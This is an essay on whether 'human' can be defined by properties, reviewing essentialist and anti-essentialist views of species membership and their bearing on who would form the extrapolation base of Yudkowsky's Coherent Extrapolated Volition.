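# Can "human" be defined by properties? Essentialist and anti-essentialist accounts of human nature and the definition an AI would need

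## What a definition of humanity for an AI has to settle

Many of the people who build or theorise about advanced AI want it to serve humanity, and to do that it needs some way to tell which beings are human. People rarely need a definition in ordinary life because they recognise one another on sight. Philosophers have been trying to define "human" for more than two thousand years, and they still disagree. The oldest approach looks for a property that all humans have and nothing else has, most often reason. Since the 1980s many philosophers of biology have argued that evolution rules out any such property. Some of their opponents defend hidden essences. Others appeal to what is normal for the species, to traits that most humans share, or to clusters of traits that tend to occur together. Still others define humans by descent instead of traits.

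AI companies already use the words "human" and "humanity" in the documents that set out how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, defines "operators" and "users" by their role in a conversation, "not by what kind of entity they are". Its opening sections often refer to "humanity" without defining it. OpenAI called human safety and human rights paramount to its mission in its *Model Spec* (2025). In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised that document around five values, including "faithfulness to human intent".

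### Whose wishes the AI would start from

The proposal that depends most on the word is older than either company. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligent AI should do if its builders could already make it do what they intend. His answer, usually shortened to CEV, was that it should do what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together.

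Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it is there. The diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A respects his decision but doesn't help him, and Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred wants in the sense that matters here, which is box B. To work out someone's volition, the AI models that person's mind and predicts what they would choose with better information, more time to think, or fewer motives that they would disown. "Coherent" adds that the AI acts on humanity's behalf only where many people's volitions agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment, gives the example that nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, while they might never agree on the best pizza topping.

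The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose wishes go into this process. They have to be actual beings, because the procedure takes minds as its input. Yudkowsky imagines the AI working from a full readout of Fred's brain state, or at least an approximate model of his mind, and "humanity" in the abstract has no brain state to read. Measuring agreement also requires actual beings. Yudkowsky writes that a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Those percentages depend on who is counted, so the builders would reverse the outcome if they added or removed enough beings.

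Yudkowsky would start from "humanity's billions as they exist today" and let them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees later. Arbital also starts from all existing humans and excludes other mammals, the dead, and intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, for reasons that have more to do with fairness and political agreement than with biology. It includes very young children, uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, and people in cryonic storage, if anyone can ever revive them.

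An AI can't avoid defining "human" by asking humanity who belongs to it, because it would need to know whom to ask. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can find out what the nonsense word "flongy" means by consulting a flongier version of himself. He was writing about wisdom, but the point also applies to "human". Nor can the process be relied on to correct a bad starting list. If a group is left off, its volitions aren't counted, so whether it is added later depends entirely on the people who are on the list. Yudkowsky concedes that even with everyone included, a coherent 80% might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%.

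### Which beings are human, and what they are like

Fixing the base requires deciding which beings are human and what makes them so, which can be called the membership question. Yudkowsky worried that if an AI extrapolated a six-month-old infant's mind entirely on its own terms, it might produce something other than a human adult, because the idea that infants grow into humans comes from genes and parents and isn't in the infant's own psychology. Practically everyone would still put the infant in the base. An answer to the membership question has to explain why that is justified when the infant can't yet talk, plan or reason about right and wrong.

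The description question is what humans are generally like, once we know which beings are human. One example is whether most humans wish they were better people. Yudkowsky guessed that they do, called his own evidence for it worthless, and then considered a world in which only 20% of people care about niceness. A good enough survey could in principle settle this, but choosing whom to sample requires at least a working answer to the membership question.

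It is easy to confuse what humans are like with who counts as human, and for an AI the confusion could be harmful. "Humans care about fairness" may be a good description of the species, but as a condition of membership it would exclude anyone who doesn't care about fairness, which in Yudkowsky's bad scenario is most people. He also suggests extrapolating "an idealized generic human" as a fallback if extrapolating real people turns out horribly. That would replace the population with a description of it, and whoever wrote the description would still have had to decide which beings to generalise from.

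Writers have used the phrase "human nature" for both questions, which is one reason the literature is hard to follow. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Human Nature*, the philosopher Neil Roughley identifies five senses of the phrase that have traditionally been bundled together, and he calls the bundle the "traditional package".

| Sense | What "human nature" refers to |
|---|---|
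| Contrastive | Whatever in humans does not come from intentional human action, and so is not culture or upbringing |
| Blueprint | The features inside a human that make it develop as it does, as an acorn has in it the plan of an oak |
| Explanatorily teleological | The mature form towards which a human develops |
| Normatively teleological | That same mature form, taken as what a grown human ought to be |
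| Classificatory | The property or properties that make an organism a member of the species |

Only the classificatory sense answers the membership question. The contrastive, blueprint and explanatorily teleological senses describe or explain beings already identified as human, and the normative sense sets a standard for them. Someone can therefore have a detailed account of human nature and no view about what makes a being human. Roughley notes that accounts that use "human nature" only to explain typical human features presuppose the ability to pick out the right organisms.

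"Human" also has several meanings. The plainest is an organism of the species *Homo sapiens*, which split from the rest of its lineage an estimated 150,000 years ago. Some claims about humans seem to cover older, related species too. Others fit only behaviourally modern humans, the populations with symbols, complex tools and coordinated hunting. Many researchers think this way of life was complete only by about 50,000 years ago. The narrowest meaning Roughley mentions includes only people who, in the 12,000 years or so since farming began, have evolved the capacities for life in large, settled, hierarchical societies. It may be reasonable to choose among these meanings when describing human psychology. But the narrowest looks dangerous as an extrapolation base, because it makes it doubtful whether uncontacted tribes count as human, and Arbital's base deliberately includes them. The species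 meaning leaves no such doubt, and most of the philosophical argument is about it.

### What it would be to have an essence

A condition is necessary for belonging to a kind if nothing can belong without meeting it. Having four sides is necessary for being a square, but it isn't enough, since a long thin rectangle also has four sides. A condition is sufficient if meeting it is enough. Being born in Paris is sufficient for being born in France, but it isn't necessary, since people are also born in Lyon. A strict definition gives conditions that are necessary and sufficient together, so that all members meet them and nothing else does.

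The kind of property the condition mentions also matters. An intrinsic property is one a thing has in itself, such as a person's genes or capacity for language. A relational property is one it has through its links to other things, such as having human parents. One way to tell them apart is to imagine an atom-for-atom copy of a person, assembled in a laboratory. The copy would have the person's genes and capacity for language, but not the person's parents.

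The standard example of a kind with a strict intrinsic definition is gold. An atom is gold if and only if it has 79 protons in its nucleus. Gold's atomic structure, which depends on that number, also explains its yellow color and other typical behavior. In the seventeenth century, John Locke used the term "real essence" for a feature inside a thing that both makes it the kind of thing it is and explains how things of that kind typically look and behave. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived the idea in the twentieth century with their theories of how words refer to natural kinds, and Kripke supposed that tigers, too, have some internal structure of this sort.

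On the traditional view, humans are like gold in that some intrinsic property, or set of properties, belongs to all humans and only humans, and makes them human. The view's slogan, "man is a rational animal", follows an ancient method of definition, which gives the wider class a thing belongs to (its genus, here "animal") and then what distinguishes it within that class (its differentia, here "rational"). In Plato's *Statesman*, a character uses a cruder version of this method to define humans as featherless bipeds.

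As a classification, the slogan "rational animal" is probably not Aristotle's, though people usually credit it to him. Roughley reports that scholars widely agree on this. In his biological writing, Aristotle explicitly rejects sorting animals, including humans, by a single distinguishing feature and says that several are needed. The word later translated as "species" was for him a term of logic with no special tie to living things, and one of his examples is justice, a species of the genus virtue. Pierre Pellegrin and David Balme, two scholars of his zoology, think he took the everyday division of animals for granted and wasn't trying to build a taxonomy. If they are right, he never asked the membership question, and "rational animal" described what humans are like or what they ought to become. The classificatory reading seems to have developed later, among Neoplatonist and Catholic interpreters.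 David Hull, a philosopher of biology who also argued that no trait is necessary for being human, still blamed Aristotle's theory of definition for it.

The history doesn't settle whether the classificatory claim is true. An AI's designers could adopt it whoever first proposed it.

### Four tests

A definition good enough to fix an extrapolation base has to include every human, exclude non-humans, and stay correct as humans change. It also has to be usable by someone who doesn't already know who is human. Defining gold as the element with atomic number 79 meets all four requirements. The definition covers all gold and excludes pyrite. It stays correct when a gold atom loses a proton, because the atom is then platinum. A chemist who had never heard of gold could use it to find some by counting protons.

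"Rational animal" has trouble covering every human if "rational" means able to reason now. Yudkowsky lists infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease as minds that might lack the complexity his procedure relies on. Most defenders' replies appeal to what is normal or potential for a being's kind rather than what that being can do. Still, an AI that applied the words literally would exclude some of the people who most need its help and are least able to object.

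Excluding non-humans matters because agreement depends on the number and strength of the wishes counted. Chimpanzees are the traditional hard case, but their numbers are limited. Software is a bigger problem because a program could meet a definition that required only reasoning or fluent conversation, and anyone with enough computers could then run a billion copies and outweigh the wishes of everyone else.

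How much human change a definition must accommodate depends on the plan for the AI. If the AI consulted the people alive on one day and never did so again, the definition would only have to be right on that day. But Yudkowsky meant CEV as a first step that could rewrite itself, so later versions could reconsider who has a say, and he wrote with trillions of future lives in mind. Some of those people may have greatly altered their bodies and minds. Writers on existential risk regularly discuss humanity's survival but are often vague about whether such descendants would count as human.

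The last requirement, that the definition work for someone who can't yet tell humans from other things, is the easiest to overlook. "Anyone with human parents" is accurate for practically everyone alive, but an AI starting from nothing couldn't apply it to a child until it had settled the question for the parents, and then for the grandparents. The AI could instead check each being against a list of typical human traits, but whoever compiled the list by studying humans already had to know which beings were human. The designers can avoid this circularity by pointing at the people around them as the AI's first examples. That settles the first and hardest part of the problem, and whichever property they choose only has to extend the group from there.

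## The argument that no trait is necessary for being human

Philosophers of biology who say that evolution rules out a defining property for humans usually have in mind the argument of David Hull's *On Human Nature* (1986). Grant Ramsey writes in *Human Nature* (2023) that this short paper "has cast a long shadow over the field". Hull used "human" in its species sense and argued that no trait could be what makes an organism human. Some steps of his argument are much stronger than others.

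### Species as lineages

Hull starts from the picture biologists have had since Darwin, in which the history of life is a tree and each species is a branch. On this picture, a species is a lineage, a line of populations connected by ancestry and reproduction. It can exist at a given moment only if it or a parent species existed just before. By contrast, any atom with seven protons is nitrogen, and nitrogen could form by chance in a universe that had never contained any. In a 1978 paper, Hull accepted the odd-sounding consequence that if animals exactly like an extinct pterodactyl evolved again from different ancestors, they would be a new species.

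Hull and the biologist Michael Ghiselin went further, holding that a species is a single individual spread out over space and time, with organisms as its parts, as cells are parts of a body. Ingo Brigandt, in *Biological Species*, calls this the dominant view among biologists, but Michael Devitt (2021), in *Defending Intrinsic Biological Essentialism*, cites a survey of 193 biologists in which only 2.94% accepted it. The argument about traits does not depend on this view. Samir Okasha (2002), in *Darwinian Metaphysics*, points out that someone who thinks of the lemon species as one scattered individual can still ask what makes a particular fruit part of it.

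Natural selection requires inherited differences between organisms. So if species are the things that evolve, and they evolve largely through selection, then variation is essential to every species, including *Homo sapiens*. Hull concluded that it is "very unlikely" that any set of invariable traits characterises the human species.

He was right to claim no more than that. Selection needs some variation, but not in every trait at every moment, and a useful mutation sometimes spreads until every member of a species has it. Okasha allows that variation by itself is no problem for an essentialist. Gold rings differ in size and shape, but their atoms all have the same number of protons. The essentialist needs a core of traits that stays the same while everything else varies, and Okasha sees no reason in modern biology to expect one.

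Hull argues from variation, not just from the fact that species evolve into other species. That fact alone is a weak reason to deny that species have essences. As Elliott Sober, another philosopher of biology, pointed out and Okasha repeats, oxygen can turn into nitrogen, but we still define elements by their atomic numbers.

### Traits that all humans have and traits that only humans have

A trait that defined humans would have to be universal (every human has it) and unique (nothing else does). Hull observed that traits are rarely both. For example, every human has a body made of cells, but so does every mouse. Traits that all humans have tend to be old, and other species have usually inherited them from the same ancestors. Sometimes another lineage has evolved the same trait separately. Newer traits are more likely to be unique to humans, but a mutation or an accident of development can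 leave someone without them.

Language is the obvious candidate for a trait that only humans have, but Hull used it to show that such a trait need not be universal among humans. Some people never acquire a language, and babies born without most of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, never could. Hull counted them all as unproblematically *Homo sapiens*, and few if any biologists would disagree. He also rejected the replies that these babies are abnormal members of a talking species or that they have an unrealised potential for speech. Roughley, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, thinks language might be enough to distinguish humans from everything else living on Earth, but he calls such traits "obviously hopeless" as necessary conditions.

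Having 23 pairs of chromosomes isn't necessary for being human either. Genes look more promising than the traits that can go missing, since they underlie those traits, but Okasha uses chromosome number as a counterexample. Most humans have 23 pairs, and our closest primate relatives normally have 24, but people with Down's syndrome have an extra chromosome and are clearly human.

An essentialist could refine the proposal by defining humans by the fusion that gave them 23 pairs of chromosomes. Two chromosomes of an ancestral ape joined end to end to form what is now human chromosome 2, and people with Down's syndrome have the joined chromosome like everyone else. This is about as good a candidate as biology has to offer, because practically every living human has the fusion and no other living ape does. But it still fails as a definition. The Denisovans, an extinct group of archaic humans,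 had the fusion too, so if they were a separate species, the trait is unique to *Homo sapiens* today only because they died out. And if a child were born with chromosome 2 split back into its two original halves, no one would propose that she belonged to another species.

Hull allows that a trait may occasionally be both universal in a species and unique to it, but he thinks this is temporary and could easily have been otherwise. If all humans happen to share some set of traits at the moment, that is "in large part an evolutionary accident", and an ethical theory based on those traits would rest on that accident.

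### How few people are typical

Hull used blood groups to show that few people would count as human if the definition required being typical of humans instead of having a particular trait.

The ABO system sorts people into groups A, B, AB and O according to the molecules on their red blood cells. Hull gives frequencies for white English people of .447 and .437 for the two common groups, which are A and O, then .082 for B and .034 for AB. Even the commonest group covers fewer than half the population. The MNS system is another set of inherited molecules on the same cells, with more varieties, and there the commonest genotype has a frequency of only .260. The genes for the two systems are on different chromosomes, so people inherit them independently and the frequencies multiply:

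.447 × .260 = .116

So only about one person in nine is typical in both respects. Each further blood-group system multiplies that fraction by another number smaller than one, and Hull ends at about one person in 500. Just six more systems would be enough to reduce one in nine to about one in 550 if half the population had the most common type in each.

Blood groups are unusually varied, but the same thing happens with traits that hardly vary. Suppose that, for each of 50 independent traits, 90% of people have the most common form. Then only about one person in 200 (0.9^50) has the most common form of all 50. So being human can't require being typical in every respect. The calculation doesn't rule out the looser idea that a human need only have enough of the typical traits, but Hull had separate objections to statistical clusters of that kind.

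Anyone can make a varied trait universal by listing all its forms and putting "or" between them. Everybody has some blood type or other, for example. In 1952 doctors in Bombay reported people whose red cells had none of the molecules that define the four ABO groups, not even the one typical of group O. Haematologists added a type to the list, which kept the claim true. Because the list can be extended to fit any discovery, the claim gives no information about humans. It doesn't set them apart either, since chimpanzees and gorillas have ABO groups too.

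Devitt quotes a similar objection from the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie. Suppose one property makes tigers striped and a different one makes canna lilies striped. If "has the first property or the second" counts as a trait, then a tiger and a lily share a trait that explains why both have stripes. Devitt replies that some either-or causes are acceptable in biology, but he agrees that not all of them are.

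### Hull's genetic figures and current ones

Hull also said that about 30% of human loci, the places on chromosomes where particular genes sit, vary from person to person, and that humans differ genetically from chimpanzees by about 3%. Nobody could read a whole human genome in 1986, and the 30% now looks far too low. Biochemists then found variants mainly by watching how proteins moved through a gel, a method that misses most changes in the underlying DNA. The 1000 Genomes Project (2015) sequenced 2,504 people from 26 populations and recorded some 88 million variants. It found that a typical person differs from the standard reference genome at four to five million places. If one variant anywhere in a gene is enough to make it variable, practically all human genes are variable.

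The 3% figure has held up better, though it depends on what one counts. The consortium that published the first chimpanzee genome in 2005 found that single DNA letters differ at about 1.2% of the positions that line up between the two species. Stretches that one species has and the other lacks add roughly another 3%. Early comparisons like this one left out the most repetitive and changeable regions. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) have since sequenced those regions almost completely in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, and including them makes the measured difference larger.

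Hull's two figures measure different things, so they don't show that people differ more from one another than from chimpanzees. Two people differ at roughly one DNA letter in a thousand, while a human and a chimpanzee differ at more than one in a hundred.

The newer data also pose a more awkward problem for Hull, because geneticists can list many positions in the genome at which every person sampled so far has one DNA letter and every chimpanzee sampled has another. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans* added seven more complete sets of human chromosomes to its comparison, to avoid mistaking a site that merely varies among people for a difference between humans and apes. Many differences remain after this check, and each looks like a small trait that all and only humans have.

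But a few thousand genomes are a small sample of eight billion people. Each child is born with about 60 new single-letter mutations. Across everyone alive, that makes nearly 500 billion, or more than a hundred for each of the genome's three billion positions. So at almost any position where a change is survivable, somebody alive today probably has a new letter, usually in one of their two copies. Positions where a change would be fatal are better candidates for universality. But a letter that a human embryo needs to survive is often one that a chimpanzee embryo needs too, so it isn't unique to humans.

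### When traits and ancestry disagree

Several of these cases rest on the assumption that the baby without a cerebrum and the child with the split chromosome are human. Hull justifies this assumption by giving genealogy priority over traits when the two conflict.

Biologists do seem to classify this way. Okasha describes sibling species, which look the same or nearly so but which biologists separate because they rarely or never interbreed. Biologists also group populations that look very different into a single polytypic species because they interbreed freely. These examples depend on interbreeding rather than descent, but both are relations between organisms, which no one could determine by examining a single animal.

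Ramsey illustrates the point with a fruit tree onto which someone has grafted apple, pear and cherry branches. An apple that looks and tastes much like a pear is still an apple if it grew on the apple branch. Shape and taste are very good evidence of what a fruit is, but the branch makes it an apple or a pear. In the same way, a hornless calf born to an Asian one-horned rhinoceros would still belong to its mother's species. Ramsey allows that, very occasionally, an odd calf might be the start of a new species. Even then, he says, the new branch would make it a new species, and the missing horn would not be enough.

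The difference between being human and showing evidence of it matters a great deal to anyone building an AI. A system that recognised humans by face, gait, speech and DNA might be right about almost everyone, but it would be detecting humans without defining them. If it rejected a badly burned man who couldn't speak, the system would be wrong, because he would still be human.

### Properties of populations

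In a 1980 paper, Sober gave a more general reason to doubt trait definitions. A population evolves when the proportions of different traits in it change from one generation to the next, but a single organism doesn't evolve. Those proportions are properties of the population, not of any member. For example, one blood group has a frequency of .447 in the English population, but no English person has that frequency. Sober concluded that a species, because it exists at the level of populations, can't get its identity from properties that its members have individually.

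Sober presented this partly as history. In the nineteenth century the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet noticed that the chest measurements of thousands of Scottish soldiers varied around their average much as repeated measurements of one soldier would. He took the average man to be the true type and everyone else to be an imperfect copy. Later in the century Francis Galton found a way to explain the spread of a trait in one generation from its spread in the generation before, without referring to an ideal man. Sober argued that once biologists could explain variation by earlier variation, they no longer needed a type to explain it.

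Sober's point about populations is persuasive about what makes a species the species it is, but less decisive about what makes an organism a member, which Roughley rightly treats as a separate question. A chess club is also a collective, with a founding date and a history that belong to no single player, yet it can have a rule admitting only people over 60. Sober's point doesn't by itself show that species have no such rule. That conclusion also requires Hull's claim that genealogy determines membership.

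Roughley also argues that a full definition of the species as a lineage would have to include both its beginning and its end. Researchers still disagree about when *Homo sapiens* split off, and the species has not ended.

### What is true and what has to be true

Okasha distinguishes two easily confused conclusions that Hull's paper supports. The first is that no trait is shared by all humans and absent from everything else. The second is that even if such a trait existed, an organism could lack it and still be human.

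The claim that no trait is shared by all and only humans is a generalisation from evidence. The evidence is strong, and the arithmetic of mutation makes it stronger than it was in 1986, but a new finding or an accident could overturn the claim. If an epidemic killed everyone except the inhabitants of one remote valley, and they all happened to have a protein found nowhere else in nature, all and only humans would from then on have that trait. An AI that defined "human" by that protein would classify every living person correctly.

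Even after the epidemic, the protein would not be necessary for being human, so it would not be what made anyone in the valley human. Sooner or later a couple there would have a baby who lacked it because of a mutation. Okasha thinks biologists would very likely class such a baby with its parents, and it is hard to imagine the parents disagreeing.

Sequencing could not establish that second conclusion, because it rests on a judgement about how we would classify the baby, and so on the claim that ancestry overrules traits. Anyone who rejects that claim can accept all of Hull's facts about variation and still believe that some trait is necessary, by saying that the baby in the valley isn't human. Few people would want to say that about a baby. It sounds less absurd about a descendant a million years from now who differs from us in nearly everything, and Hull's own view allows new species to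 branch off.

Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion concerns only membership of a biological species, so a lawyer or a theologian could still use "human" in some other sense. It also covers only intrinsic traits. Okasha is explicit that the case against species essences doesn't apply to relational properties, so descent from other humans could still be a necessary condition.

### Which step the critics reject

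Ramsey reduces Hull's argument to two premises. The human species has no essence, and a nature is an essence, so humans have no nature. Ghiselin accepts the argument. In 1997 he wrote that evolution shows that "human nature is a superstition". Ramsey compares this to biologists giving up the *élan vital*, the force once supposed to distinguish living things from dead ones. He also suspects that Ghiselin, like Hull, assumed that a nature has to be an essence.

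Most defenders of human nature reject that assumption. In *A Plea for Human Nature*, Edouard Machery responds to sceptics, including Hull, that human nature consists of the traits humans tend to have because of how their species evolved. Ramsey points out that calling lions aggressive by nature doesn't imply that a gentle lion isn't a lion. His own account includes the whole pattern of human traits, even the rare ones. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discussion of Maria Kronfeldner's book *What's Left of Human Nature?*, both Machery and Kronfeldner think that accounts like Ramsey's include too much. Accounts that treat human nature as a standard that a particular human may fail to meet also don't define a nature as whatever makes someone human.

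Machery and Ramsey may well be right about the phrase "human nature", but their accounts address what humans are like, not what makes something a human. A trait can be common among humans, or belong to a pattern found across human lives, even if some humans lack it. Hull's best-known critics therefore agree with him that no trait is necessary for being human.

The critics who matter most for a definition think the human species does have an essence. Some, including Paul Griffiths and Joseph LaPorte, say a species' essence lies in its history. Hull's argument leaves this open because he was attacking intrinsic essences. Others follow Richard Boyd, who loosened the notion of an essence so that a cluster of traits could count as one even if none of them is strictly necessary.

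Devitt argues against Hull that every species has an essence that is at least partly intrinsic and probably mostly genetic, and that variation among its members is no evidence against this. *Does the anti-essentialist consensus about species rest on a mistake?*, a later reply to Devitt, describes philosophers of biology as "virtually unanimous" in opposing his view, and traces that consensus to work by Hull, Sober, John Dupré and Philip Kitcher between 1978 and 1984.

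## The claim that humans share a hidden internal essence

Devitt's view revives Locke's idea of a "real essence", the inner feature that puts a thing in its kind and explains its typical looks and behaviour. Locke contrasted it with a "nominal essence", the list of features people associate with a word, which for gold might be yellow, heavy and easy to hammer flat. He thought real essences were mostly beyond human knowledge, so that in practice people sort things by their nominal essences, but chemists later discovered the real essence of gold.

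Kripke argued in 1970 lectures that words such as "gold" and "tiger" apply to things because of their hidden structure, not because they match a list of properties. A tiger that loses a leg is still a tiger. If explorers found animals that looked exactly like tigers but turned out to be reptiles, nobody would conclude that some tigers are reptiles. Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes hold a clear, drinkable liquid with a different chemical make-up from Earth's water, and said it isn't water. Neither philosopher tried to work out the inner structure of tigers. A human essence of this sort would be an inner structure that makes someone human and also causes typical human features, such as language and an upright walk.

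Philosophers of biology were unimpressed. Devitt recalls in *Hilary and me* that Michael Ruse placed Putnam and Kripke "somewhere to the right of Aristotle". Putnam's and Kripke's examples also depend on intuitions about what people would call a tiger, which are weak evidence about biology. Devitt (2023) defends much the same conclusion in *Biological Essentialism*, which opens with a reprint of his 2008 paper "Resurrecting Biological Essentialism", but he starts from the way biologists explain things.

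### The argument from explanation

Wildlife documentaries often contain statements about whole species. Indian rhinos have one horn, polar bears have white fur, and ivy grows towards sunlight. These statements are true, and that can't be a coincidence, so something must make them true.

One answer to the question "why do Indian rhinos have one horn?" describes how their ancestors came to have one. Another describes what happens inside a rhino today that makes one horn grow. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished these two kinds of explanation, and the philosopher Philip Kitcher called the second kind "structural". Devitt's argument is about structural explanations. Kitcher's example is the hinge of a clam-like mollusc. A structural explanation of the hinge's shape traces the successive interactions between tissues or cells as the animal grows, and perhaps identifies the genes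 that switch on at each stage.

The environment only partly explains a species' typical features, since two-horned and one-horned rhinos still differ when they live in the same zoo. Devitt concludes that something in each Indian rhino, present from the fertilised egg and probably largely genetic, makes it grow a single horn in normal conditions. Together, the inner causes of all a species' typical features make up what he calls the intrinsic part of its essence.

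Most of his critics accept a good deal of this. The controversial part is the claim that these inner causes make the animal a rhino, when they might only make it look and behave like one. His reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. Members of a species share many typical features, and this is no accident.
2. In normal conditions, something inside each member causes those features.
3. An animal has those features because it is a member of the species. Biologists do say that an animal is striped because it is a tiger.
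4. So whatever makes it a member must include the inner thing that causes the features.

Sober, who thinks species have no such essences, said that a species essence would have to be a causal mechanism that acts on each member and makes it the kind of thing it is. Devitt accepts that standard and thinks the genetic property meets it.

### What Devitt concedes to history

Devitt calls his doctrine "partly intrinsic" because he accepts that ancestry matters too. In 2008 he accepted the consensus on this without arguing for it, but he has since defended it. On his account a tiger needs both the right inner structure and the right history, so the atom-for-atom laboratory copy of a person would lack the history required to be human. He has a small reservation about ancestry because some lizard species that arise by hybridisation may have originated more than once. Kitcher had used these lizards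 to question whether every species is connected by descent.

In *Historical Biological Essentialism*, Devitt (2018) rejects the view that a species' essence is purely historical. He asks its defenders why they believe it and what exactly an essence consisting only of relations is. The obvious answer to the second question, that a tiger is an animal whose parents were tigers, doesn't explain what made the parents tigers.

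Devitt also argues that the shape of the tree of life is not enough to define a species. Suppose species A splits into B and C. Going by shape alone, we could describe each new species only as the one that descends from A and is distinct from the other. That description would not distinguish lions from tigers or explain why only tigers have stripes. Devitt instead holds that a species' history consists of organisms with one inner nature evolving into organisms with another, so the historical part of an essence depends on the intrinsic part.

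Devitt's criticism is fair when applied to definitions that use only relations and no names. It has much less force against a definition that names a particular population, such as "descended from the people now living in Kenya", which we can use without describing Kenyans' internal properties. Devitt considers a version of this kind of definition that uses a "type specimen", the preserved organism to which biologists attach a species' name. He allows that comparing an animal with a specimen may be a handy way to identify it. But he calls the idea "explanatorily hopeless" as an account of what makes an animal a lion, because being related to one particular lion, whom he names Leo, doesn't explain why lions have manes or why they can breed with Leo and not with a tiger.

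That complaint assumes that whatever makes an animal a lion must also explain what lions are like. His critics deny this in different ways.

### Barker and the network of gene transmission

The most common argument against inner essences relies on definitions of "species". Mayr defined species as groups of populations that interbreed with one another and not with other groups. Wilson, in *Realism, Essence, and Kind*, drew the usual conclusion that two organisms belong to the same species because of their relations to each other, not because of anything inside them.

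Devitt replies that this confuses two problems. Mayr's definition explains what makes tigers a species rather than a subspecies or a genus, but not what makes an animal a tiger. Similarly, an account of what makes some objects tools rather than toys wouldn't explain how a hammer differs from a saw. Tigers could be a species because they interbreed, and they could interbreed because of an inner nature that makes each of them a tiger.

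In *Specious Intrinsicalism* (2010), Matthew Barker answers that the standard definitions do settle, at least implicitly, what makes two organisms members of the same species. On his account, two humans belong to the same species because a network of gene transmission connects them and barriers to reproduction separate that network from other animals. He asks why being human should involve anything more than taking part in these processes.

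Devitt's reply uses Cecil, the lion killed by a hunter in Zimbabwe in 2015. A network of the same sort connected Cecil to other lions, so Barker's formula explains why Cecil belongs with other lions and why humans belong with one another, but not what makes one group lions and the other humans. This criticism is correct, but the formula is easy to repair by specifying the network that includes the people reading this sentence. Devitt would object that belonging to that network doesn't explain why people talk or walk upright, which brings back his demand that membership explain typical features.

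If a species is a single lineage, inner structure is not enough to make an animal a member of it. Animals that evolved separately from zebras would not be zebras even if they had the same inner structure, just as Hull's second pterodactyls would be a new species. Devitt can accept this because he also requires the right history. The remaining dispute is whether an animal with the right history could fail to be a zebra because of its inner structure.

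### Ereshefsky: explaining a trait is not a condition of membership

Marc Ereshefsky, also writing in 2010, agrees that zebra embryos contain mechanisms that cause stripes, and that a full explanation of the stripes would mention both those mechanisms and the ancestry that passed them down. But he objects that biologists explain some characteristics of an organism by citing others "without the added metaphysical claim" that those others are essential to belonging to the species.

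In 2008 Devitt argued that "zebras have stripes" works like a law of nature. He concluded that if something were a zebra, it would have the inner cause of stripes, which makes that cause essential. Two critics, Tim Lewens and Matthew Slater, persuaded him that this conclusion doesn't follow, and he withdrew the argument in 2021. He now relies on the claim that a zebra is striped *because* it is a zebra. On this view, the essence of zebras is whatever property in fact causes them to be as they are.

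The new answer depends on that "because". People say that someone has an Australian accent because she is Australian, and this is a good explanation, even though being Australian is Devitt's own example of a property that consists entirely of relations. The accent has an inner cause, in how she learned to move her tongue and lips, but that cause doesn't make her Australian. Her nationality explains the accent because it indicates where she probably grew up. "Because it's a zebra" could explain an animal's stripes in the same way, by indicating that the animal comes from a population in which nearly every embryo has the mechanism for stripes.

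Devitt would say that this turns a structural explanation into a historical one. Perhaps it does, but a biologist who says "because it's a zebra" needn't mean more than the historical explanation, and she can describe the mechanism if she wants the structural one. Ereshefsky has the stronger argument here, because the biologist loses nothing by leaving out the claim that an animal without that mechanism couldn't be a zebra.

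### Leslie: one trait, several causes

Sarah-Jane Leslie (2013) objects to an earlier step in the argument. She grants that something inside each African rhino causes its horns, but points out that the same thing needn't cause the horns of every other rhino. Her cautionary example is jade, which people took for one substance until chemists found two, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike for different reasons.

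Devitt agrees that rhinos could have turned out like jade, but he thinks a shared cause is the best explanation of a shared feature, and that taxonomists act as if they agree. Biologists long counted all African elephants as one species. In 2001 researchers found a deep genetic division between the forest and savannah populations and proposed treating them as two species. The International Union for Conservation of Nature has assessed them separately since 2021. Biologists have also split many other species whose members look alike, after genetic data showed that each was really two.

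These cases are weaker evidence for an inner essence than Devitt suggests. Populations that stop interbreeding accumulate genetic differences, so someone who defines species by descent would also look for a deep division like the one in the elephant study.

Leslie's best examples are features that reliably develop from different starting points. Guinea pigs normally have three toes on each hind foot, but the combination of genes and other factors that produces the toes can vary between animals. She says the genetic causes of female genitalia in human infants can also vary. If the inner causes differ, it is hard to see which of them all guinea pigs, or all girls, share.

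Devitt answers by citing Denis Walsh, who argued in 2006 that organisms have natures in something like Aristotle's sense. Walsh locates these natures in how organisms develop. Genes work together in large regulatory networks, and if a mutation or an experimenter disables one gene, the network often still produces its usual result in another way. This flexibility keeps bodies working while genes and surroundings change, and Walsh thinks adaptive evolution depends on it. He concludes that evolutionary biology needs the natures that people say Darwin abolished.

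Walsh uses natures to explain how organisms develop and evolve, but he doesn't need them to sort organisms into species. He could agree with Hull that ancestry determines whether an animal is a guinea pig and still hold that its developmental capacities explain its toes. Devitt makes the stronger claim that all guinea pigs share one complicated underlying nature, which can produce three toes by several routes, whereas jadeite and nephrite share no such nature.

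It is hard to say when several causes count as one nature. Lewens objected that anyone could list whichever genes produce a feature in the various members of a species and call the list a pattern, however messy. In his 2021 paper Devitt replied that there must be "a certain underlying unity" and left biologists to describe it. His 2023 book adds a test, which is whether an organism that got a feature in one way could have got it in the other. A guinea pig that got its toes by one route might have got them by the other, but a tiger could not have got its stripes the way a striped lily does.

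This test classifies tigers and lilies correctly, but those cases were already clear. It would be hard to apply in a difficult case, because deciding whether the same individual animal could have developed by another route requires knowing which changes to its genes would leave it the same kind of animal, and the test was meant to help settle that question.

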